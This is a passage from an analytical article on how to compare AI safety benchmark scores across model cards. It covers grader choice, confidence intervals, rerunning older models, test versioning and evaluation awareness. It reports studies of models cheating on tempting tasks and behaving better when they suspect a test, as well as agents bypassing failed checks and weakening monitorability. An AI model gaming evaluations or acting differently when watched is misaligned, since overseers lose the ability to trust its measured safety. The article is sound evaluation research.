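*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) measured how much a score changes when only the grader changes. It combined 100 harmful requests with nine known jailbreak techniques to make 900 prompts, and collected one response to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Eight graders then each sorted all 900 responses into refusals, evasions, compliant answers and gibberish, using the same written rules.

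The share of responses that the graders labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Without the three small graders, which had 8 to 9 billion parameters, the range was 12.2% to 24.8%, so the highest share was still about twice the lowest. On responses from a second model, the share ranged from 0% to 19.9%.

The small graders erred systematically, mostly by labelling compliant answers as evasions, especially where the jailbreak had asked for a story or a historical account. The rules described an evasion as a retreat into fiction or general information without harmful detail, and the small graders seem to have relied on the fictional style and missed the harmful content. The grader that found no compliant answers still agreed with the study's reference grader on 78% of the responses, because most responses were clear refusals. The fault is obvious from a count of each label, so Bin Safi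 recommends publishing these counts beside any success rate.

Rewording the grader's instructions can matter as much as replacing the grader. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm, by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply them to responses from six models. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%. Much of the variation came from prompts about copyright, where the rate varied by almost 40 points, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category. The models at the top and bottom of the safety ranking kept their places, but those in the middle often swapped.

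In other studies, changing the grader made little difference. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how models recognise and respond to physical risks, had two other graders rescore five models, and no score changed by more than 1.5 points. In *VEILED-SH* (2026), a test of responses to indirect signs of self-harm, three graders differed by 0.5 to 7.8 points, and the order of the systems stayed broadly the same. Both tests gave the graders reference material for judging each response, which probably left less room for interpretation. But agreement doesn't prove accuracy. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes harmful requests on which several graders were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong.

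The effect of changing the grader can be large or small. It tends to be larger when the grader is a small model, the category is open to interpretation, or the models being compared have similar scores. The developer can measure it with little effort by having both graders score the same saved responses.

Graders may also disagree because they define success differently, in which case neither is necessarily wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A grader that only checked for refusal phrases counted the attack as successful 96.0% of the time, while one that checked for specific and convincing help counted it as successful 2.7% of the time. They inspected 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The two percentages measure different things, so correcting for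 grader error can't reconcile them.

False alarms build up over repeated attempts, as in OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test, so Nguyen and colleagues advise checking the grader over the full number of attempts as well as on single responses.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect grader would give slightly different results on another set of prompts. Suppose that an older model fails on 3% of 1,000 prompts and a newer one fails on 2% of a different 1,000 from the same source. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between two such rates is:

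(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

The difference between the two scores is 1 ± 1.4 points, or about −0.4 to 2.4. The newer model may be better, but the data are also compatible with no improvement or a slight decline.

Running both models on the same prompts usually narrows the interval. With separate sets, one model may get easier prompts by luck. With a shared set, both face the same prompts, and those on which both pass or both fail say nothing about which model is better. Only the prompts on which they differ count. If *b* prompts defeat only the older model and *c* defeat only the newer one, out of *n* in total, and *d* is the difference between the two rates, the interval becomes:

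*d* ± 1.96 × √(((*b* + *c*)/*n* − *d*²)/*n*)

In every row below, the older model fails on 30 of 1,000 prompts and the newer one on 20.

| Prompts | Both fail | Only the older model fails | Only the newer model fails | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sets | – | – | – | −0.4 to 2.4 |
| Same set | 0 | 30 | 20 | −0.4 to 2.4 |
| Same set | 15 | 15 | 5 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Same set | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

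*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that the benefit of a shared prompt set depends on how far the same prompts are difficult for both models. The benefit disappears if their failures don't overlap. Successive models from one developer probably share many weaknesses, so a shared set should usually help. But readers can't calculate the narrower interval from two percentages alone. They also need the number of prompts on which both models failed, or the developer's own interval for the difference. Without either, they can use the interval for separate sets, which is usually a cautious substitute.

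Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured these effects across many tests and pairs of models. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, a typical pair had to differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant if the analysis ignored the fact that both models answered the same questions. Accounting for this reduced the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging several answers to each question reduced it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang found that when both models answer the same questions, this variation usually matters more than the choice of questions. A safety test that collects only one response per prompt may therefore miss real differences that repeated runs would detect.

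The number of prompts can also overstate the amount of evidence. A test with 1,000 prompts might consist of 100 requests, each combined with ten jailbreaks. A model that resists one version of a request is likely to resist the others, so the results aren't independent. If the correlation between versions of a request is 0.3, the interval for each model's rate is almost twice as wide as the simple formula gives. Both *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and Kaplan correct for this by calculating the uncertainty from whole groups of related prompts.

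As a check, Kaplan suggests running the same model through the test twice. The two scores should be almost the same, and the gap between them shows how much of any later difference could be noise. Kaplan also recommends that anyone who reports "no change" state how large a change the test could have missed.

Using more prompts reduces sampling error but doesn't fix the other problems. In the earlier example, an improved grader lowered the observed rate by 1.9 points with no change in the model. On 100,000 prompts, that false improvement would have a very narrow confidence interval and look highly significant.

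### A checklist

Readers can decide whether two scores are comparable by checking each row of the table. The overall verdict is the worst verdict from any row. Anything a card doesn't disclose counts as changed.

| Check | Comparable | Comparable with a correction | Not comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a failure | Same | Changed, but published label counts allow a recount under one definition | Changed, with no way to recount |
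| Prompts | Same set, or random draws from the same source | Different mix of categories, with a score for each category | New or harder prompts |
| Attempts and attacker | Same | Different number of attempts, with results for each prompt | Different attacker, or only totals |
| Model settings and safeguards | Same | Changed, with the effect measured on each model affected | Changed, with an unknown effect |
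| Grader | Same, with similar error rates on both models | Error rates known for each model | Changed or unchecked, with unknown error rates |

Once two scores have been judged comparable, or the correction has been made, the next step is to calculate the confidence interval for the difference between them. If the interval includes zero, the comparison is still valid, but it doesn't show that either model is safer.

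The office-task scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show how a correction works. Suppose one card had given Sol's rate without the approval instructions and the next had given Astra's rate with them. OpenAI also measured Sol's rate with the instructions, so a reader could use that rate instead, and the apparent improvement would shrink from almost 16 points to 5. The StrongReject scores that OpenAI published in October and November 2025 would fail either the check on prompts or the check on graders, because something in the test changed and OpenAI did not disclose what.

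If the table is applied strictly, most pairs of cards will be classed as "not comparable", because developers seldom publish a grader's error rates for each model. A very large difference can still be informative. Suppose that a score falls from 40% to 5% after a change of grader, that the new grader is accurate, and that the old one had a sensitivity of 90%. If the model had stayed the same, the old grader would have wrongly flagged about 37% of acceptable responses. If the developer's own checks rule that out, the model very probably improved, though by an unknown amount. For a fall from 7% to 5%, a false-positive rate of under 3% would explain the whole difference.

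## Running older models on the new test

Most pairs of model cards fail that checklist because the test changed between them and outsiders can't tell by how much. The developer can find out by running an older model on the new test. If it also runs the new model on the old test, it can separate the effect of changing the test from the effect of changing the model.

### The four scores

The full design needs four scores, one for each model on each test. These failure rates are invented:

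| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 20% |
| New model | 2% | 15% |

The new model did better than the old one on both tests, but its card reports a higher failure rate (15%, compared with 4% on the old model's card) because the new test is much harder. A reader who compared only the two cards would conclude that failures had almost quadrupled.

The 11-point rise can be split into a test effect and a model effect, but the split depends on which change comes first. Changing the test first raises the old model's rate from 4% to 20% (+16), and changing the model then lowers the rate to 15% (−5). Changing the model first lowers the rate from 4% to 2% (−2), and changing the test then raises it to 15% (+13). Neither order is more correct. The results differ because the new model's rate is 5 points lower than the old model's on the new test, but only 2 points lower on the old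 test.

Failures fell by more percentage points on the new test, but by a larger proportion on the old test, where they halved, compared with a drop of a quarter on the new one. Readers can see this if the developer publishes all four scores.

Readers can make a sound comparison of the two models on the new test without the new model's score on the old one. That score would still be a useful check, because either test can favour the new model. The old test's questions may have leaked into the new model's training data, and the developer may have built the new test around the old model's mistakes. If the new model leads on both tests, neither explanation alone accounts for both results.

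### Fresh scores and copied scores

In the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI compared the new model with two dated versions of GPT-5 Instant. The new scores for those older versions showed that the Production Benchmarks had changed.

Anthropic's cards also include scores for earlier models, some of which are new, while others seem to come from a previous card. The table compares three cards from 2026: June (Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards), July (Claude Opus 5) and September (Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1). All the scores are rates of safe responses or refusals, so higher is better.

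| Test | Earlier model | June card | Later card | Likely source of the later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, API | Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 97.09% (September) | Copied |
| Harmful requests, API | Fable 5 | 96.94% | 96.94% (September) | Copied |
| Harmful requests, Anthropic's chat service | Fable 5 | 98.51% | 99.54% (September) | New run |
| Malicious coding requests | Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 90.25% (July) | Copied |
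| Malicious coding requests | Opus 4.8 | 95.24% | 89.42% (July) | New run or new grading |
| Malicious computer use | Opus 4.8 | 81.70% | 81.70% (July) | Copied |

A model's score varies from run to run, so one that matches an earlier card's to the last digit was probably copied. Copying is legitimate if the test hasn't changed. But Anthropic prints almost the same caption under most of these tables, stating that earlier models' results differ from previous cards because of evaluation updates. The caption appears under both copied and new scores, so readers have to compare the digits to tell which are which. Printing the test date beside each score would make this unnecessary.

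Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% on harmful requests in the chat service. Compared with Fable 5's June score, this would have suggested that failures had fallen by two-thirds. But Anthropic also published a new score for Fable 5, which was almost identical to Fable 5.1's. Fable 5's score probably rose because of changes to the software around the model, such as system prompts and filters. Anthropic had warned in June that it updates these on a different schedule from its models.

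On the malicious coding test, a comparison with June's scores could have raised a false alarm. Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the malicious requests, 6 points below Opus 4.8's June score but level with its July score. Anthropic doesn't explain in the July card why Opus 4.8's score fell. Opus 4.8 also helped with more of the permitted requests in July (99.82%, up from 94.84%), so it may have become more compliant under a different system prompt or setting. The grader may also have changed, as Anthropic had announced in June for this test. Mythos 5's July score looks copied from June, so the July table may mix two versions of the test. Opus 4.8's move from 5 points ahead of Mythos 5 in June to about 1 point behind in July is therefore weak evidence about either model.

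Copying scores can also mix test set-ups. In June, Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its filters on, but it describes the tests in that part of the September card as run without them. The effect is probably small here, since Mythos 5, tested without the filters, scored within 0.2 points of Fable 5.

Anthropic generally takes scores for other companies' models from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards, and only sometimes runs the tests itself. A competitor's row may therefore be a cross-card comparison, even though it is in the same table.

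Anthropic has run older models on tests that didn't exist when it released them. In July, it introduced a test of long conversations about elections and ran it on Opus 5 and four earlier models. In October, Anthropic (2026) published results on its Transparency Hub from a newer prompt-injection test of Claude Haiku 5.5 and its 2025 predecessor, Haiku 4.5. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 83.2% of the time against Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5.

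A new test can be unfair to the older model even when both models are run on it. In another prompt-injection test, Anthropic used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against previous Claude models. On coding tasks, 58% of its attempts worked against Haiku 4.5 and fewer than 0.1% worked against Haiku 5.5. Haiku 5.5 is probably much more robust, but the choice of attacker favours the newer model, as the choice of jailbreak prompts did in the Astra card.

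### When two tests give different answers

Readers can sometimes get all four scores by combining two cards. Anthropic replaced one prompt-injection test and rebuilt its test of covert influence campaigns between the June and July cards. Both cards include Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Higher scores are worse on all these tests.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, old test, 100 attempts | 9.6% | 4.8% |
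| Prompt injection, new test, 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.6% |
| Voter-suppression campaign, old test | 73.3% | 67.1% |
| Voter-suppression campaign, new test | 21.0 out of 32 | 24.0 out of 32 |
| Polarisation campaign, old test | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| Polarisation campaign, new test | 24.0 out of 32 | 23.5 out of 32 |

The results of the two prompt injection tests agree well. In both, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about half as often as attacks on Opus 4.8, even though the scenarios, attacks and number of attempts changed between them.

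On the voter-suppression campaign, Opus 4.8 was the more capable model on the old test and Mythos 5 on the new one. In the new, more demanding simulation, models had to find phone numbers and email addresses to open accounts, and the operator could change the campaign's goal halfway through. Anthropic also changed the score from the average share of 70 criteria met to the median of eight runs at the highest difficulty. The reversal may mean the models have different strengths, or it may be chance, since eight runs are few and Anthropic gives no margin of error. The old and new scores are on different scales, so readers can't calculate a test effect in points and can only compare the models within each row.

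OpenAI found a disagreement of this kind with GPT-5.1 Thinking. On the Production Benchmarks, it did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which some users got one model and some got the other over the same period. In that test, GPT-5.1 Thinking gave undesired responses less often than its predecessor, with high statistical confidence. Each comparison used the same test for both models, but the two tests cover different situations. The Production Benchmarks use long, difficult conversations that already contain bad answers from earlier models, while the A/B test measures ordinary use.

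### Matched tasks in V3AST-Bench

Comparing two models on one test is harder when the older model can't do some of the tasks, because a model that fails at a task may never reach the point where it could cause harm. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for coding agents, addresses this problem by pairing each of its 212 risky tasks with a harmless twin that needs similar skills. In one risky task, the agent has to merge a code change, but a required check has failed and the only way to proceed is to bypass it. The check passes in the harmless twin. Programs, rather than an AI grader, inspect the agent's computer afterwards to see whether the agent caused harm.

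Each model attempted every task and every twin four times, and it failed a risky task if it caused harm in any attempt. A risky task counted towards a model's score only if the model completed the task's twin all four times. This prevents a model from appearing safe because it was unable to do the task, but it also means that each model's score covers a different set of tasks.

Feng and colleagues therefore compared generations using only the cases that counted for both models. A case is one task in one harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The Claude and GPT models each ran in four harnesses, which makes 848 possible cases for each model. Of these, 719 counted for both Claude models and 812 for both GPT models.

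| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cases | 719 | 812 |
| Only the older model caused harm | 227 | 77–92 |
| Only the newer model caused harm | 7 | 14–26 |
| Both caused harm | 176 | 465 |
| Harmful runs where both caused harm, older model | 95.0% | 93.6% |
| Harmful runs where both caused harm, newer model | 76.6% | 89.0% |

Feng and colleagues don't report how many cases only one GPT model failed, but the possible ranges can be calculated from their other totals. On the shared cases, the failure rate fell from 56% for Opus 4.6 to 25% for Opus 4.8, and from about 68% for GPT-5.5 to about 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Matching the cases was necessary to find out whether it would change the results, but it made little difference, since the rates on each model's own set of cases are almost the same.

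Claude's improvement also depended on the kind of attack. The failure rate fell by 40.4 points when the harmful instruction was hidden in files or other material the agent read, and by 20.6 points when the user made the request directly.

Feng and colleagues caution that these comparisons are descriptive and do not isolate the effect of training, partly because the models' settings differed. In Mini-SWE-agent, the simplest harness, Opus 4.6 ran without extended thinking and Opus 4.8 ran with it. Opus 4.8 caused harm in 23% of runs with thinking and 27% without, though the temperature also changed. That difference is small compared with the gap between the models. In Claude Code, which requested the same thinking effort from both models, the failure rate still fell from 52.8% for Opus 4.6 to 20.9% for Opus 4.8, so the settings probably explain little of the Claude result.

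The GPT models had a similar mismatch in OpenAI's Codex, where GPT-5.5 used medium reasoning effort and GPT-5.6 Sol used low. In Mini-SWE-agent, both used medium, and the improvement was similar (7.6 points, compared with 6.8 in Codex).

### METR's revised task suite

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, judged by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes half the time. A longer horizon means a more capable model. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It then estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes these results:

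| Model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals, which are wide. But estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, so progress looks faster on the new suite. GPT-5's horizon is 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old suite and 59 times on the new one. Comparing GPT-4's old estimate with GPT-5's new one gives a ratio of 25, which is wrong for both suites.

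For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one, or from growth of about 4.6 times a year to 6.9. The two estimates use slightly different sets of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different spread of difficulty, but it considers the new suite better overall and accepts a slight change in what the suite measures.

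The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the old and new tests agree, because METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and reused the old ones.

METR had also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the two changes, it ran some models on both suites with both programs. For o3, this gave four estimates:

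| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Inspect | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

As in the invented example, the split depends on which change comes first. The tasks add 22 minutes and the software adds 3 if the tasks change first, but the software subtracts 16 and the tasks add 41 if the software does. The estimates are too uncertain for either split to mean much on its own, though o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with Vivaria on the old tasks. On the new tasks, all three models that METR tested scored about the same with either program, and METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the shifts.

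### Obstacles to running older models

METR left out 19 models. Some were no longer available, and others had been so far from the frontier that new estimates were unlikely to affect the trend. The oldest would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

Adapting the software can make the comparison less fair. Feng and colleagues found that Claude models lose their earlier reasoning between steps in Codex, as GPT models do in Claude Code. They built a fix for Claude models in Codex and confirmed that it worked, but left these pairings out of the main comparison because the fix would have changed the system they were testing. A developer running an old model with new tools also has to choose between adapting the software and leaving the model out of the comparison, and should describe any changes it makes.

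Leaving out the tasks that an older model can't attempt can also make that model look safer only because it can do less. On the newer prompt-injection test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts against Haiku 5.5 in 0.2% of coding scenarios, 4.0% of tool-use scenarios and 24.4% of scenarios in which the model operates a computer through its screen, for an overall rate of 7.1%. An equally vulnerable model that couldn't operate a screen would have an overall rate no higher than 4.0%. Comparing the two models only on tasks that both can attempt avoids this problem.

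Elicitation is often unequal too, because testers tend to adjust their software for the newest model. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR slightly modified its usual software for o1 and o1-preview. Using identical settings keeps the test constant, but those settings may not suit the older model. Choosing the best settings for each model shows more fairly what each can do, but some of the difference in scores then comes from the testers' effort.

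Anthropic's reporting also makes models harder to compare. For many safety tests, it averages the results with and without thinking if users can switch thinking on or off, but reports only the result with thinking if the model always thinks. In July, an automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 with thinking and 17.44% without it. Anthropic published both figures for that test, but an average of about 12% would have made Opus 4.8 look worse beside a model that always thinks.

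Safeguards can stop outsiders from testing a model at all. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the less capable Opus 4.8. On the coding benchmark ProgramBench, this fallback rate was 100%. A developer can switch off its safeguards for a comparison, but outsiders usually can't, and the provider may have changed the filters since an older model's first test.

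The extra work is a smaller obstacle if the developer adds only one predecessor. Feng and colleagues needed 1,696 runs for each model in each harness. Those runs take roughly 90 hours in total, or about half a day with eight running at once. METR's suite needs about 1,800 runs per model at Epoch AI's figure of eight runs per task, and its longest tasks would take a human eight hours or more. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its capacity is limited, so it may measure new models late or skip them. Rerunning older models takes up some of that capacity.

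### Preserved weights and access for outsiders

An older model can be run on a new test only if its weights, the numbers it learned in training, still exist. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models put into significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The company says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number, and it lists lost research on past models among the drawbacks of retiring them.

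The promise should let Anthropic run its old models on future tests, but it doesn't give outsiders the same ability. When Anthropic made the commitment, it was only exploring whether to keep some models publicly available after retirement. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praised the commitment as going beyond anything he had seen at other labs, but thought much work remained to find practical ways to keep old models accessible.

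To repeat a test of an older model as users knew it, a developer has to keep the system prompt, filters and settings as well as the weights. Saved answers are a partial substitute because a new grader can score them, but they don't help when the test prompts change.

Outsiders can keep their own copies of open-weight models. Feng and colleagues ran three of Alibaba's Qwen models on their own hardware, including the 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8, which let them compare those two generations without relying on the developer's service. Outsiders have to test closed models before the developer withdraws access. METR ran o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on its new tasks while both models were still available, though it had to use the old software.

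## Keeping a test fixed and linking it to its replacement

A developer that leaves its test unchanged has less need to rerun old models, because it can compare new scores directly with earlier ones, including those of models nobody can run any more. But few tests stay useful for long, so the developer also needs a way to compare scores from the old test with scores from its replacement.

### What has to stay fixed

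Keeping the same prompts is not enough. The developer also has to fix:

- the share of prompts in each category
- the grader, including the exact model snapshot, its instructions and the cutoff for a failure
- the attack budget, meaning the number of attempts, the length of each conversation and the attacker's own model and settings
- the tools, time limits and other software around the model
- the scoring rule, including how it treats repeated attempts and runs that crash.

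Some parts of a test are hard to hold constant. If the grader is a model hosted by another company, that company can retire it, but the developer can keep its own copy of an open-weight grader. A test that uses the live web changes as pages appear and disappear, so the developer needs a stored copy of the pages. When an attacker model adapts its prompts to each answer, the developer can't keep the prompts the same, only the attacker model, its instructions and its budget.

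A fixed attack set measures resistance to attacks that were already known when the set was made. Suppose 500 old jailbreaks succeed 30% of the time against one model and 2% against its successor. The new model may have become better at recognising harmful requests in general, or it may have learned the patterns in those 500 prompts, and only testing it on new attacks can show which.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses such attacks. According to a government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. But the time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold improvement. A fixed set could have missed both results. However, the time also depends on the red-teamers' skill, which nobody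 can hold constant.

### Version numbers in public test libraries

Inspect Evals is a public library of more than 200 tests for Inspect, AISI's testing software. Its *Task Versioning* document requires every test to have a version such as 3-A. The maintainers must raise the number whenever a change could mean that a model's results can't be compared between versions. Such changes include new prompts, data or scoring logic, and any bug fix that affects results. The letter changes when users have to run the test differently, for example because an option was renamed. If only the letter changes, old scores are still comparable.

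Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* illustrates the rule with MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. Between versions 3-A and 4-B, a week apart in February 2026, the maintainers raised the time limit to six minutes per sample. The guide gives these illustrative scores:

| | Version 3-A | Version 4-B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 95.5% |

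Someone who tested GPT-4o before the upgrade and GPT-5 after it would see a gain of 4.6 points, of which 1.1 to 1.5 would come from the upgrade. The standard errors are 4 to 7 points, so the rest could easily be chance.

The guide suggests either rerunning the older model on the new version of the test or installing the old version for the new model. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to install an old version, and treats results as comparable if their logs have the same version number. A matching version number is reasonable evidence that the test was the same, but the two models may still have run with different settings, or one may have seen the questions in training.

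Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* includes an example entry for StrongReject, the jailbreak test that OpenAI adapted. The entry records a fix to how the software selects the grader and labels the test "v2-B". If OpenAI had numbered its own adaptation, readers could have seen at once that its October and November 2025 scores came from different versions. They would still have needed one model's scores on both versions to know how much the change affected the results.

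The *Task Configuration Reference* for the LM Evaluation Harness, another widely used library, tells contributors to raise a test's version after any breaking change and to document the change in the test's README. The harness includes the version in every output, according to *Versioning Tier-2 implementations*, the documentation for eval-toolkit, a library that copied the idea.

A test's version number doesn't cover the software that runs it. LM Evaluation Harness' *Migration Guide* explains that the developers replaced the scoring system between versions 0.4 and 0.5, but existing test files kept working unchanged. A change in the scoring code could therefore affect results while the test's own version stayed the same. Anyone who reports a score should give the versions of both the test and the software.

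MLCommons, an industry consortium, numbers the versions of AILuminate, a chatbot safety test it launched in December 2024. Developers can practise on one set of prompts, but MLCommons grades their systems on another set that it keeps private. This makes leaks less likely, though outsiders can't see how the private prompts changed between versions. MLCommons sets most grades by comparison with reference models, so replacing those models could change a chatbot's grade even if its answers and the prompts stayed the same.

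### How a fixed test ages

Most fixed tests eventually saturate, but a saturated test can still be worth running, because a later model can do worse. Mowshowitz's review of the card for *Claude Opus 4.8* gives an example from a test of social bias. Some of its questions don't contain enough information to answer, and Opus 4.8 correctly recognised this 99.9% of the time. Other questions contain an answer that fits a stereotype. On these, accuracy fell from 88% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Opus 4.7 and 72% for Opus 4.8, which often replied that the answer could not be determined. If Anthropic had retired the test because the first kind of question was saturated, it would have missed this decline.

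Leaks can make an old test easier. BrowseComp, which measures how well models find obscure information online, has leaked onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) also reports cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Encryption may prevent accidental leaks, but it didn't stop a capable agent that searched for the answers. As models get better at searching and programming, such a test can become easier even without further leaks.

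A developer can also train towards a test without training on its questions. If staff choose training data and checkpoints by their results on the same prompts, they will tend to pick whatever suits those prompts. To check for this, the developer can write or sample new prompts from the same source and run both models on them. These failure rates are invented:

| | Fixed prompts | New prompts from the same source |
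|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 5% |
| New model, if it improved generally | 1% | 2% |
| New model, if it improved only on the test | 1% | 5% |

The fixed prompts alone would give the same result in both cases.

### Evaluation awareness

A newer model may detect that it is being tested on a task that its predecessor treated as real work. If it behaves differently as a result, the two models' scores no longer measure the same thing, even though the developer did not change the test.

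Anthropic's automated behavioural audits examine transcripts of a model's conduct, and Anthropic reports how often this kind of awareness appears in them. Awareness shaped a choice in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) presents and critiques these figures.

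An investigator reviews each transcript using interpretability tools, which give some view of a model's internal processing, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means that the tools found no sign of awareness of being tested. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence was weak or that the awareness was unconnected to anything the model did. Anthropic counts only scores of 6 or more, which require a link to a concrete choice or action. The share of transcripts in which Mythos 5.2 suspected a test could therefore be much higher than 43%.

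The main criticism in cheema's post is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This makes the 43% hard to use. Mythos 5.2 might have behaved better in those transcripts because it suspected a test, in which case the audit overstates how safe the model is. It might also have made choices that had no effect on the safety result. The post adds that confusing wording and incomplete results make it unclear even how common awareness was.

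Other measures can disagree. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos did, but Petri, an automated auditing tool, gave the opposite result. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic seemed confident that Petri's result was wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI also reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

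AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This is compatible with Anthropic's 43%, because a model can consider the possibility without acting on it, and the two organisations used different scenarios.

AISI's wider subject was monitorability, the extent to which monitors can catch a system that does something undesirable. The monitors are often other AI models that read an agent's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If a model's written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what it is doing, counting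 the remarks about tests in that reasoning will also become a poorer measure of evaluation awareness.

A better way to learn whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its score is to change that awareness and compare the scores. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced it. In November 2026, peralice (2026) ran a simpler outside test, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat. The line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

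| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 leads its predecessor by 23 points without the line and by 46 points with it. A model that recognised the test unaided might show the larger lead, and readers could mistake the extra 23 points for better conduct in general. The result is tentative, since it comes from one environment and the author chose the line because it seemed likely to have a large effect. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, which suggests that its low cheating rates on purpose-built traps may not carry over to real work.

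OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable situations from real use. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective of the test moved its score substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong objective moved the score in the other. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

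The two results may not conflict. The line added to Fable's task mentioned agent behaviour as well as a benchmark, which gave the model a good clue about the objective. The models and tasks also differed. Both results suggest that developers should find out what a model thinks a test is for, as well as whether it suspects a test.

Written reasoning may not reveal this reliably. *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts* found, across about 32,000 runs of six models, that test-like wording in the prompts predicted changes in refusals better than the models' own remarks about being tested. The evidence is mostly correlational, and no single added phrase had a statistically reliable effect.

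Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, argues that keeping details of tests out of the data that models learn from is feasible and would help at least in the short term, but acknowledges that the case is mainly conceptual. This remedy would apply only to future models. For an existing fixed test, a developer can run both the old and the new model with and without a line like the one above, and publish all four scores.

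### Linking two tests

Once a test has aged too much, the developer has to replace it. Linking puts the old and new scores on one scale, using models or questions that the two tests share. The usual method comes from educational testing, where students often take different exams. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer, or of a safe response, follows this formula:

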